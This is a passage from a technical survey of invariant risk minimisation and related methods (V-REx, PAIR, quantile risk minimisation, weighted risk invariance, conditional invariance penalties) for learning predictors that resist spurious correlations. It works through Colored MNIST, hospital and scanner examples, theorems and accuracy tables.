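Kamath and colleagues reduced the task to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour, so that the solutions can be computed exactly. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared error, ERM predicts 0.89 when both bits indicate +1, and −0.31 when the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1. The sign of ERM's prediction always matches the colour, so it is wrong in 90% of test cases. Both IRM and its version with a scalar classifier predict 0.5 or −0.5, depending only on the digit. Their mean squared error is 0.75 in every environment, while ERM's rises to 1.97 in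 the test environment.

Colored MNIST is limited evidence for IRM in general. The task has one spurious feature, whose relation to the label visibly changes between the training environments, and one stable feature, whose relation to the label doesn't change. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that some existing domain adaptation methods could in principle solve it equally well, because the distribution of digits and the label frequencies are the same in every environment.

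### Assumptions and the original guarantee

IRM assumes that some representation of the recorded inputs has a stable relation to Y across the source and target environments. Arjovsky and colleagues derive this from a causal model. New environments may change the distributions and mechanisms of the inputs in any way that keeps the causal graph free of cycles, but the average of Y given its direct causes must stay the same, and the variance of the noise in Y must stay within a finite range.

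A hidden variable can break this assumption even if no mechanism changes. In the bridge-function example, 68% of patients who test positive at one source hospital have the disease, compared with 34% at the other. The test result is therefore a spurious feature, and IRM would have to discard it even though it is the only recorded input.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this case from others involving a hidden confounder U. If the effect of U on the label stays fixed and only the accuracy of a recorded trace of U changes, IRM can drop the trace and use the other inputs. If the effect of U on the label changes, IRM fails. If the distribution of U changes, as in latent shift, IRM's success depends on whether the other inputs carry enough stable information.

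Grunenwald and colleagues also point out that label shift is a problem for IRM because it changes p(y | x) and therefore the best predictor. When the label causes the inputs, IRM can still work if the label frequencies stay the same.

How the training environments differ also matters. Splitting the data by a consequence of Y, such as whether a patient later had surgery, can destroy the stable relation. Peters and colleagues show that their method is safe to use when the data are split by a variable that Y does not influence, such as year of admission.

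For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee. The label is a linear function of hidden stable features plus independent noise, and the d recorded inputs are a linear mixture of these and other, possibly spurious, features. If a representation that keeps r dimensions is invariant across more than

d − r + d/r

sufficiently different training environments, then it is invariant across all environments. With 20 inputs this means more than 12 environments for r = 10 and more than 39 for r = 1. They call the requirement pessimistic, and the linear example above shows why: the formula asks for more than three environments, but two were enough. They were unable to prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, so the guarantee does not cover Colored MNIST.

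Finally, invariant risk minimisation requires environment labels, a modest demand that common practice makes harder to meet. For example, the images in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, but its creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would be alike.

### What discarding a feature costs

A spurious feature can be very informative. In the linear example, using X2 as well as X1 would reduce the mean squared error from 1 to 0.5 in one training environment and from 4 to 0.8 in the other. IRM excludes X2, so its predictor has the higher error in both environments and in any target environment that resembles them.

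Whether discarding colour improves accuracy depends on the target environment. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, predicting from colour is right as often as colour agrees with the label, and predicting from the digit is right 75% of the time. Discarding colour therefore helps only if the agreement in the target is below 75%. It was 80% or more in both training environments, and we can't tell from the data how far it will fall. IRM protects against a large change in the agreement, but it loses accuracy if the agreement doesn't change.

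Grunenwald and colleagues measured this effect in text classification. They trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model (DistilBERT), using three collections of texts and three ways of creating a spurious feature. One way was to insert a particular word throughout each text, so that it matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test. When the task was to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, ERM's accuracy fell from 81% on data like the training data to 12% in the test, while IRM's fell from 76% to 67%.

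Across all nine combinations, IRM was 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM on data like the training data and 7 to 58 points more accurate on the test data. IRM's advantage tended to grow with the difference between the training environments. These tests favour IRM because they reverse the spurious relation completely. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracies under the shift, which is impossible without labelled data from the target.

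The trade-off was tighter when the spurious feature was itself meaningful. In another experiment, some film reviews contained an actor's name, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The test set included unmodified reviews, reviews where the name was helpful, and reviews where it was misleading.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
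| Unmodified reviews | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Helpful name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Misleading name | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All test reviews | 73.9 | 70.4 |

With λ = 100, IRM depended much less on the names but was less accurate overall, even on reviews without them. With a weaker penalty of λ = 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, slightly better than ERM, but most of the dependence on the names remained.

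## When invariant risk minimisation fails

The guarantee for IRM covers linear problems with many environments, but most applications involve neural networks and a handful of environments. In 2026 Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original paper, described the evidence that IRM improves on ERM as "limited". Lopez-Paz attributed this partly to each label containing too few bits of information to determine the stable relationship, and partly to the difficulty of solving the constrained problem exactly. Theoretical work since 2020 gives more specific reasons, some of which apply even with unlimited data.

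### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which the label is +1 or −1, and the frequency of each label is the same in every environment. Given the label, the stable features follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed mean, and the spurious features follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean depends on the environment. The recorded inputs are an invertible function of both kinds of features. When this function and IRM's representation are both linear, IRM recovers the best predictor based on stable features if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, barring degenerate cases, its optimum uses spurious features.

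For example, suppose a scan contains one stable measurement, which averages +1 in patients with a disease and −1 in the rest. The scanner also leaves two marks, A and B. At one source hospital, A averages +2 in patients with the disease and −2 in the rest, while B is pure noise. At the other source hospital, A and B swap roles. All the noise is independent with variance 1, and half the patients have the disease. Each mark's relation to the disease changes between the source hospitals, but the sum A + B has exactly the same relation at both, so IRM's invariance condition does not exclude the sum. The stable measurement alone predicts the disease with 84% accuracy, the sum alone with 92%, and the two together with 96%. At a target hospital where the sign of A is reversed and B is noise, the combined predictor is right only 28% of the time.

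A third source hospital whose scanner left no informative marks would solve the problem, because A + B would be pure noise there. In general, each environment imposes one linear equation on the weights of the spurious features, and each of these weights is an unknown. Unless the equations outnumber the unknowns, some combination of spurious features looks stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this combination alone can predict better than the stable features, as in the example, if it separates the classes more widely relative to its noise.

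The earlier linear example had one spurious feature and two environments, which is just enough environments for invariant risk minimisation to work. Images probably have far more spurious features than there are environments to train on.

### Environments unlike the training ones

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that satisfies IRMv1 almost perfectly and still fails. They place a ball around the average values of the spurious features for each training environment and label. The predictor uses only the stable features inside these balls, but outside them it uses all the features, as ERM would.

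In high dimensions, moderately large balls contain almost all the training data. With 100 spurious features of variance 1, a typical point lies about 10 units from its mean, and at most about 4 in a million lie more than 14 units away. The penalty is negligible because it shrinks with the square of the fraction of points outside the balls. The number of examples needed to distinguish the construction from a truly invariant predictor grows exponentially with the number of spurious features.

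If the mean of the spurious features in a new environment is far from their mean in every training environment, nearly all cases from the new environment fall outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like one trained by ERM. If the spurious relation reverses strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting, since ERM should also do well if the training environments cover the possibilities. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows that a bad near-optimal predictor exists but not that training finds it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. In Colored MNIST, every combination of digit and colour occurs in both training environments, so there is no unfamiliar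 region of this kind, and IRM clearly beats ERM.

### Predictors that only look invariant

IRMv1 can fail even when the environments overlap completely, because its penalty only detects whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the risk. Kamath and colleagues show this on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST with less label noise, where the digit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases in every environment, while the colour disagrees with it in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other.

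Let a be the prediction when both bits indicate +1, and b the prediction when the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1. The opposite inputs get the same predictions with the signs reversed. If the colour disagrees with the label at rate β, the derivative in the penalty is zero when

0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b + β [ 0.8(b² − a²) + a − b ] = 0.

For this to hold at two values of β, the bracket and the rest must both be zero. The bracket is zero if a = b, which gives the invariant predictor (a = b = 0.8) and the zero predictor. It is also zero if a + b = 1.25, which gives two more solutions, (a, b) = (0.96, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.96). Both depend on the colour, so the original IRM constraint excludes them. With a scalar classifier, however, IRM gives the solution (0.96, 0.29), because it has the lowest training error of the four.

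| | a | b | Error, β = 0.2 | Error, β = 0.25 | Error in test, β = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| IRM, original constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRM, scalar classifier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

The errors are mean squared errors, which Kamath and colleagues halve. Their test figure for ERM is 0.28, although the predictions in the table give 0.30. The scalar version relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher test error. Raising λ makes this worse, because it moves IRMv1 from the ERM predictor towards the scalar solution. Adding environments with similar values of β does not help, because a predictor that satisfies the equation at two values of β satisfies it at all of them.

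These extra solutions appear only when the digit disagrees with the label in less than about 15% of cases, so they do not exist in the original Colored MNIST, which has 25% label noise. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with the lower label noise, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but did no worse. The predicted disadvantage was clearer in a network that processed the greyscale image and the colour separately.

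All three predictors in the table assign the same labels, because the sign of the prediction always follows the digit. Their accuracy is therefore 90% in every environment, and only the confidence of the predictions suffers. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) gives the exact point at which ERM switches to the shortcut. The model again has a stable bit and a shortcut bit, whose errors are independent given the label, and ERM is a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Its labels follow the shortcut if the shortcut is right more often than the stable bit in the pooled training data. ERM therefore follows the colour in the original Colored MNIST, where the colour is right 85% of the time and the digit 75%, but follows the digit in the low-noise version, where the colour is right 77.5% of the time and the digit 90%.

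Following the shortcut does harm only if, in the target, the shortcut is right less often than the stable bit. In one of Li's simulations, the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training and the stable bit 77.5%. The rule ERM learns tends towards an error rate of 65% in one target and 15% in another, compared with 22.5% for the stable bit in both. If the stable bit is never wrong, ERM still gives the shortcut some weight, but too little to cause any misclassification.

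### Unequal losses and sampling error

IRM can also choose badly among predictors that really are invariant. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, two inputs, X1 and X2, each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3X1 given X1 and 0.3X2 given X2, so either input alone gives an invariant predictor, but the two together do not. A zero carries no information about the label. X1 is zero in a third of cases in every environment, but the share of zeros in X2 varies, so X2 predicts the label better in some environments than in others.

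If X2 is rarely zero in the training environments, IRM selects X2. The mean squared error of the predictor based on X2 ranges from 0.91 to 1.00 across the possible environments, and 1.00 is no better than always predicting zero. Using X1 gives 0.94 in all of them. The difference is small here, but more training environments of the same kind would not correct the choice. Requiring the joint distribution of the label and the representation to stay fixed would select X1, but no representation can meet this requirement if the label frequencies differ between environments.

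How the environments vary determines whether a relationship that is stable in training remains stable elsewhere. Suppose a single parameter determines the probabilities in each environment. If the probabilities change continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many training environments from one quarter of its range do not guarantee stability over the rest. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter (their values on a short interval fix them everywhere) and the inputs take finitely many values, almost any two training environments are enough to guarantee stability for IRM with an unrestricted classifier. For the scalar version, the proof by Kamath and colleagues requires a continuum of environments.

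These results use exact probabilities, and sampling error breaks exact invariance. With 25% label noise and colour disagreement rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, IRM finds the invariant predictor. To imitate a finite sample, Kamath and colleagues changed the rates slightly, for instance from 25% to 24.5% and from 10% to 10.5%. No useful predictor then satisfied the scalar constraint exactly, and the solution became the zero predictor. IRMv1 can tolerate such noise because its penalty is finite, but λ should not be too large for the sample, and a small λ leaves the predictor close to ERM. Kamath and colleagues suggest that increasing λ at a suitable rate as the data grow may resolve this trade-off.

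### Conflict between risk and penalty

IRMv1 fails in the low-noise example for every value of λ. The scalar solution and the invariant predictor both have a penalty of zero, so the scalar solution, which has the lower training risk, always has the lower objective. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes this in terms of multi-objective optimisation. A predictor is Pareto optimal if no other predictor improves on it in one objective without being worse in another. The invariant predictor here is not Pareto optimal for risk and penalty.

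Minimising a weighted sum of risk and penalty can miss a Pareto optimal predictor. Suppose three predictors have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1 and penalties of 1, 0.6 and 0, and let λ be the weight on the penalty. The middle predictor has a lower sum than the first only if λ is above 1.5, and a lower sum than the third only if λ is below 0.67. No λ meets both conditions, so minimising the sum never selects the middle predictor, although it may be the best compromise.

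Chen and colleagues address both problems. They first add a third objective, V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between environments. In the two-bit example, the invariant predictor has the same risk in every environment, unlike the two extra solutions. Chen and colleagues prove that the three objectives together admit only the original invariant predictors for any two-bit problem of this kind. They then replace the weighted sum with an optimiser called PAIR, which adjusts the weights during training to approach a specified balance between the objectives.

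The proof assumes that the stable feature is equally noisy in every environment. In the linear example with noise variances of 1 and 4, the correct predictor has risks of 1 and 4, so V-REx would penalise it.

| Test accuracy (%) | Original Colored MNIST | Low-noise version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| V-REx | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| IRMv1 and V-REx, weighted sum | 65.8 | 81.6 |
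| IRMv1 and V-REx, PAIR | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 72.2 | 86.5 |

V-REx alone gives most of the improvement on the low-noise version, and PAIR's lead over it is within the variation between runs. PAIR still needs the user to state how much each objective matters. Chen and colleagues generally used relative preferences of 1, 10¹⁰ and 10¹² for the risk, the IRMv1 penalty and V-REx, and found the results fairly insensitive to the exact values.

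The same conflict affects the choice between trained models. When Chen and colleagues selected IRMv1 models by their accuracy in the training environments of Colored MNIST, accuracy in the reversed environment was 9.9%, as bad as for ERM. Selecting by both accuracy and the penalty raised it to 24.2%, still far worse than guessing.

### Training and network size

Some apparent differences between IRM methods come from how researchers train and test them. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that earlier work on Colored MNIST had computed every gradient on all 50,000 training images. Small batches make the gradient noisier, which helps training escape poor local solutions. With batches of about 1,000 images, the average accuracy of seven IRM methods rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and most of the differences between the methods disappeared.

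They also tested each method in 19 environments, with colour disagreement rates from 5% to 95%, instead of the usual single test environment at 90%. At 90%, a method that trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them ranked above IRMv1. IRMv1 ranked higher at rates below 40% and had the better average. A high score in one reversed environment may therefore mean that a predictor has learned to use colour the other way round.

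A more basic problem is that a large network can make the IRMv1 penalty zero by memorising the training labels. For squared error, the derivative in the penalty is 2E[(f(X) − Y) f(X)]. If a network reproduces every training label, f(X) − Y is zero for every training example, so the penalty is zero in every environment. The penalty is then as low for a network that classifies cows by their green background and memorises the exceptions as for one that has learned their shape.

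With the logistic loss, the penalty approaches zero as the margins grow, without reaching it. If every example has a margin of 10, the squared derivative is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying it by a λ of 100,000 adds 0.02 to the objective. At a margin of 15, the penalty adds 0.000002. As with importance weights, the effect of the penalty then depends on whether training stops before the network fits every training example.

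The experiments are consistent with this explanation, though they do not isolate it. Zhang and colleagues widened the hidden layer of the usual Colored MNIST network beyond its 390 units, and nearly all the IRM methods lost accuracy. At 800 units or more, the most resistant methods included a version of IRM that promotes sparsity, another that uses Bayesian inference, and the team's own new method. At the usual size, with small batches, the sparse and Bayesian versions were less than half a percentage point more accurate than IRMv1. These two versions therefore help mainly by protecting against excess capacity, and they cannot supply variation that the training environments lack.

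### When nobody recorded the environments

If the environment labels are missing, the analyst can infer them from the errors of a model trained with ERM. The analyst splits the examples into groups chosen so that the model's predictions violate the IRM condition as strongly as possible.

In the original Colored MNIST, ERM predicts from the colour, so the split separates images whose colour agrees with the label from the rest. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups, so IRM can keep the digit and discard the colour. In the low-noise version, ERM predicts mostly from the digit, so the same procedure would tend to separate the images by whether the digit agrees with the label, and IRM would discard the digit.

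No rule for splitting pooled data into environments can always identify the stable feature. Suppose the digit and the colour each agree with the label in 80% of cases, independently given the label. The data could come from two equally large environments in which the digit's rate is 80% in both and the colour's is 90% in one and 70% in the other, or from two in which the roles are reversed. Both cases give the same pooled distribution, so we cannot tell them apart however much pooled data we have. Inferring environments therefore requires something more, such as a recorded date or location, or the assumption that ERM relies on the spurious feature.

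Researchers can also construct environments if they know what should stay the same, as Grunenwald and colleagues did by inserting words into texts. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, build groups of reasoning problems that share a logical structure, because ordinary problem collections are not grouped this way. Lopez-Paz considers the choice of environments a central obstacle even when the records exist, and quotes a social science conclusion that there is no "golden recipe" for it.

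### The information bottleneck

Another proposed repair adds an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that retains the least information about the inputs among those that satisfy the invariance condition. This is meant to remove spurious features that the invariance condition alone would allow. For instance, if an animal's shape fully determines its label, a representation of both shape and background also has a stable relation to the label, and the bottleneck would drop the background.

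Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* when an information bottleneck fails. If every cow in the training environments stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background predicts the label perfectly and takes less information to represent than the animal's shape. The bottleneck then keeps the background and discards the shape, which no classifier on top of that representation can recover.

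The smallest representation that is optimal in all the training environments provably loses information about the stable features unless one of three further conditions holds: (1) the training environments together contain every combination of stable and spurious features, (2) the representation is already invariant, or (3) the analyst knows transformations that change only the spurious features and requires the predictor to remain optimal under them. With a limited set of environments, an analyst cannot verify conditions 1 and 2 from the training data.

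Vuong and colleagues trained on three of the four image styles in the PACS dataset (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested on the fourth. Increasing the strength of the bottleneck from 1 to 100, the default in the original method, reduced average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1% when sketches were the test style, but hardly changed when photographs were. Sketches lack the colours and textures that are easy clues in the other styles, so this pattern fits the explanation.

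The theory is narrower in scope than the title suggests, because it assumes that the stable features contain all the information the inputs hold about the label, and that every value of those features appears in at least one training environment. Colored MNIST violates the first assumption, because colour helps predict the label even when the digit is known.

### Diversity and computing time

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, return to the linear Gaussian setting and measure how much the environments differ. Their parameter γ is the size of the differences between environments in the average spurious features, given the stable ones. Suppose there are d dimensions, of which k are stable, and m environments that differ only in how the label affects the spurious features. The number of examples needed per environment is then proportional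 to

k(d − k) / (m γ²).

Halving the number of environments doubles the data requirement, while halving γ quadruples it. If γ is zero in this model, no amount of data identifies the stable features. The environments must also vary in enough directions, because a large difference in one spurious feature provides no information about the others. In general, this requires more environments than spurious dimensions, the same threshold Rosenfeld and colleagues found. Fewer can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

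Even when the data determine the answer, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with a single stable direction that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be hard. This worst-case result holds even with only two environments. In simulations with 20 features, typically four of them stable, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

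Extra structure can make the problem easy again. For example, fast or nearly fast methods come close to the best possible accuracy if the stable part depends on only a few of the inputs, or if each spurious feature's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments. The sparsity in the first case is a property of the problem, unlike the sparsity that sparse IRM imposes on the network. Zhou and colleagues suggest computing the spurious features' correlations with the label in each environment before blaming the training method.

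In the scanner example, this check succeeds where IRM fails, because mark A has a correlation of 0.89 with the disease at one hospital and 0 at the other, while the stable measurement has a correlation of 0.71 at both. The check works because each mark is a separate input. If a network had already combined the marks into a feature equal to A + B, that feature would have a correlation of 0.82 at both hospitals and would pass the check.

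More diverse environments help ERM as well as IRM. Zhou and colleagues made the environments in a version of Colored MNIST more diverse by raising γ from 0 to 0.8. IRM's accuracy in the worst group rose from 61% to 84%, and ERM's rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%. IRM already led by seven percentage points at γ = 0, where it could not detect from the environments that colour was unstable, so at least that part of its advantage must have another cause.

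## Invariance when the stable features also shift

A feature can keep the same relation to the label in every environment while its own distribution changes. For instance, smokers may have the same risk of lung cancer at every hospital, even if some hospitals treat many more smokers. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason et al., 2024) calls this invariant covariate shift. It is a weaker assumption than ordinary covariate shift because p(y | x) has to stay fixed only for the stable features, not for all the inputs together.

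A shift in the stable features causes problems when some of their values leave more uncertainty about the label than others. Suppose that at every hospital, a scan gives the wrong diagnosis for 5% of patients with a clear image and 30% of patients with a borderline one. Borderline images make up 20% of scans at one source hospital and 80% at another. Each scanner also leaves a mark that happens to predict the disease, but better at one hospital than the other.

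| | First hospital | Second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of borderline images | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate when predicting from the scan | 10% | 25% |
| Error rate when predicting from the mark | 15% | 20% |

The scan is the right basis for prediction, but its error rate differs by 15 percentage points between the hospitals, while the mark's differs by only 5. A method that selects the predictor with the most equal risks across hospitals will therefore select the mark. If the mark's relation to the disease reverses at the target hospital, predictions based on it could be wrong 80% of the time.

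### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed equalising risks as an alternative to IRM. Their starting point is that the changes between training environments may continue in the same direction, only further. If a predictor's risk rises from 0.15 in one environment to 0.20 in another, a further step of the same size would take it to 0.25. The minimax version of risk extrapolation (REx) minimises the worst of these extrapolated risks,

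max Σ_e λ_e R_e(f), where the λ_e add up to 1 and none is below λ_min.

When λ_min = 0, the worst-case risk is the highest training risk. With two environments and λ_min = −1, the worst case puts a weight of 2 on the higher risk and −1 on the lower one, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.25 for the mark and 0.40 for the scan. As λ_min falls further, only predictors with equal risks across environments remain acceptable.

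V-REx, the simpler version, minimises

Σ_e R_e(f) + β Var(R_1(f), …, R_m(f)).

Krueger and colleagues found the variance version more stable and more accurate than the minimax version. Setting the penalty weight β to 0 gives ERM, and a very large β forces the risks to be equal. In the hospital example, the two error rates add up to 0.35 for either predictor, so any positive β favours the predictor that uses the mark.

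Requiring equal risk across environments can nevertheless identify causal coefficients. Krueger and colleagues consider a linear model and set one input at a time to a fixed value x. If the predictor has the wrong coefficient on that input, its risk is a quadratic function of x, which takes any given value at most twice. Equal risk across three different settings of each input therefore forces every coefficient to its causal value. The proof requires that the inputs include all the causes of Y, that nobody intervenes on Y itself, and that Y is equally noisy in every environment.

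They also claim an advantage over IRM under covariate shift. If p(y | x) is the same in all environments, there is nothing for IRM to discard and it should do no better than ERM, but REx can still make a model of limited capacity spread its errors more evenly. In a variant of their example, a model has to output a single number c for every case, although the right answer is 1 for some cases and 0 for the rest. The ones make up 10% of one training environment and 20% of the other. ERM gives c = 0.15, and minimising the higher training risk gives c = 0.2. The risks are equal only at c = 0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 whatever the mix. In a target environment with 90% ones, ERM's error would be 0.65. Equalising the risks avoids this but roughly doubles the average training error, from 0.13 to 0.25.

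Here the unequal risks come from a model that is too simple, whereas in the hospital example they come from noise that no model could remove. REx treats the two cases alike, as Krueger and colleagues acknowledge. They note that it can force equally bad predictions everywhere even if some examples are less noisy than others.

V-REx beat IRM on three versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour also differed between the training environments. When the imbalance was severe, none of 340 randomly chosen training settings brought IRM above chance. V-REx did better than chance in 4%, 24% and 2% of the trials, depending on the version, but it would be hard to find the settings that work without labels from the target environment.

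### Equal risks and equal predictors

REx requires the same *risk* in every environment, while IRM requires the same *optimal predictor*. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, compare the two conditions in the linear model used earlier to explain IRM, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Let v1 be the variance of X1, vY the variance of the noise in Y, and v2 the variance of the noise in X2. The predictor aX1 + bX2 has a mean squared error of

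(a + b − 1)² v1 + (1 − b)² vY + b² v2.

The risk stays the same when one of these variances changes only if that variance's coefficient is zero. The table shows the equal-risk predictor with the lowest error, provided that changes in different variances do not offset each other.

| Variances that change | Best equal-risk predictor | Its error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v1 | A mix of X1 and X2 | vY v2 / (vY + v2) |
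| v2, or v1 and v2 | X1 | vY |
| vY, or v1 and vY | X2 | v2 |
| vY and v2, or all three | None | – |

(For the first row, Eastwood and colleagues give X1 or X2 alone, whichever has the smaller noise variance. Minimising the formula with a + b = 1 gives a mix with b = vY / (vY + v2), which has a lower error than either.)

The regression on X1 alone has a coefficient of 1 in every row, so it always satisfies IRM's condition, though other predictors sometimes do too. Equalising the risks selects X1 only if the noise level in Y is the same in every environment. The earlier example belongs in the third row, because v1 and vY were both 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Equalising the risks there selects X2, which has an error of 1 in both environments. In the target where X2 = −Y + noise, that predictor has an error of 9, compared with 1 for X1.

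Simulations by Krueger and colleagues show the same weakness. When the noise in the effects of Y varied across environments, the average squared error of REx's coefficients was at most 0.008. In one variant where the noise in Y varied instead, the error for the coefficients on those effects was 19.2, compared with 0.1 for IRM. Subtracting each environment's label variance from its risk did not solve the problem, and it made the estimates worse where REx had worked.

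The better condition depends on the purpose. If vY rises to 100 in the target and nothing else changes, predicting from X1 gives an error of 100, while predicting from X2 still gives an error of v2. Eastwood and colleagues therefore recommend equal predictors for finding causes and equal risks for stable performance. The second recommendation relies on the relation between Y and X2 also holding in the target.

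Their own method treats environments as random draws and minimises the α-quantile of the risk, the level that the risk stays below in a fraction α of environments. At α = 0.5 this is the risk in a typical environment, and as α approaches 1 the method forces the risks to be equal. An analyst may find α easier to choose than β, since α is roughly the probability that the predictor's risk in a new environment will stay below that level, though estimating this probability precisely takes many environments. On Colored MNIST the method scored 71.4%, against 71.6% for V-REx and 69.7% for IRM. All three needed an initial period of ERM training and scored between 52% and 56% without it.

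### Weighting the risks

Wong and colleagues keep the idea of equal risks but first correct for the shift in the stable features. Write z for the stable features and p_i(z) for their density in environment i. The weighted risk of environment i relative to environment j is

R_ij(f) = E_i[ p_j(z) ℓ(f(X), Y) ],

so an example counts for more if its stable features are common in the other environment. If f uses only z, this equals

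∫ p_i(z) p_j(z) E[ ℓ(f(z), Y) | z ] dz.

The expected loss at each z is the same in both environments, and swapping i and j leaves the product of densities unchanged. Therefore R_ij = R_ji, however noisy some values of z are.

In the hospital example, the densities are the shares of clear and borderline images. Predicting from the scan gives the first hospital a weighted risk of

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.056,

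and the second hospital has the same figure. If the mark is wrong equally often for clear and borderline images, its weighted risks are 0.32 × 0.15 = 0.048 and 0.32 × 0.20 = 0.064. The method, called weighted risk invariance (WRI), adds a penalty λ Σ (R_ij − R_ji)² to the ordinary training loss. This penalty is zero for the scan and positive for the mark, the reverse of V-REx's preference.

Ordinary importance weights on all the inputs would not have this effect, because spurious features depend on the label. Weighting by them can change the relation between z and Y and make a stable feature look unstable. Ratios of the densities of z alone would work in principle, but they require overlap and can become very large. Products of densities avoid both problems. Where the environments do not overlap, the weights are zero, so the penalty has no effect there and the predictor follows ERM.

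Wong and colleagues prove that WRI removes spurious features in a linear model where Y = w·z + noise and the spurious features are multiples of Y plus noise. A linear predictor whose weighted risks are equal must give the spurious features zero weight if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the weighted environments differ in enough directions. The second condition holds with probability 1 for density ratios, but they only conjecture that it does for the products used in practice. The theorem also assumes that the noise in Y has constant variance, so it does not cover the unequal noise that motivates the method, although the equality R_ij = R_ji does cover that case.

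WRI allows the noise to depend on z but not on the environment. In the linear example with vY = 1 and vY = 4, the weighted risk of X1 is four times as high in one environment as in the other, so WRI would reject X1, as V-REx does.

### Learning the densities and the predictor together

The weights depend on the density of the stable features, which the method must itself learn. WRI therefore alternates between two steps. It trains a representation and predictor with the density models fixed, then updates a separate density model of the representation for each environment. The loss also includes a term that rewards high density at the training examples. Without this term, the method could make the penalty vanish by learning a representation on which the environments do not overlap.

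This procedure is not guaranteed to converge to the stable features. In a two-dimensional test with exact Gaussian densities, it converged to them even when all the initial weight was on the spurious feature. Estimating densities is much harder in high dimensions.

For the main experiment, Wong and colleagues modified Colored MNIST so that some digits had noisier labels than others. In a second version, the mix of digits also differed between environments. They first computed the penalties on a simplified version with two inputs, the digit and the colour. With the shifted mix, V-REx's penalty was 0.0011 for predicting from the digit and 0.0004 for predicting from the colour, so it favoured the colour. WRI's penalty was 0 for the digit and 0.0008 for the colour. The table gives the test accuracy on images.

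| Test accuracy (%) | Same mix of digits | Different mix of digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| V-REx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
| WRI | 75.1 | 74.7 |

V-REx loses nine points under the shift in digits, while WRI loses almost nothing. IRM loses six points, although its condition still holds for the digit. Wong and colleagues attribute such losses to sample size. IRM's penalty averages a gradient over the whole data set, which can hide violations confined to a small region. In a simulation with widely separated environments, IRM still relied on the spurious feature even with about 10,000 examples.

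All the models were chosen using validation data from the test environment, so these accuracies are what the methods can reach, not what an analyst without target labels would get. On five collections of real images, WRI averaged 62.5% accuracy and ERM 62.0%.

The learned densities could also be used to flag cases unlike the training data, but they detected mirrored digits with an AUROC of only 0.595. IRM's confidence achieved 0.565, and the difference is smaller than the standard error.

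### Features that are stable given the label

Weighting can also correct for changes in label frequencies. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, look for features φ(X) whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment. This condition suits problems where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. IRM's condition instead concerns the label given the features.

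The basic method, the conditional invariance penalty (CIP), minimises the average training loss plus a penalty on the distance between p_i(φ(x) | y) and p_j(φ(x) | y) for every label and pair of source environments. The importance-weighted version, IW-CIP, also applies the usual label-shift correction, which estimates the target's label frequencies from unlabelled inputs and weights the source examples to match.

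Wu and colleagues prove that, under structural models in which the sources identify the right features, the target risk of IW-CIP exceeds that of the best conditionally invariant classifier only by a finite-sample error. Other classifiers may do better, because IW-CIP discards features that vary between sources even if they would help in the target. The guarantee also assumes that features stable across the sources remain stable in the target.

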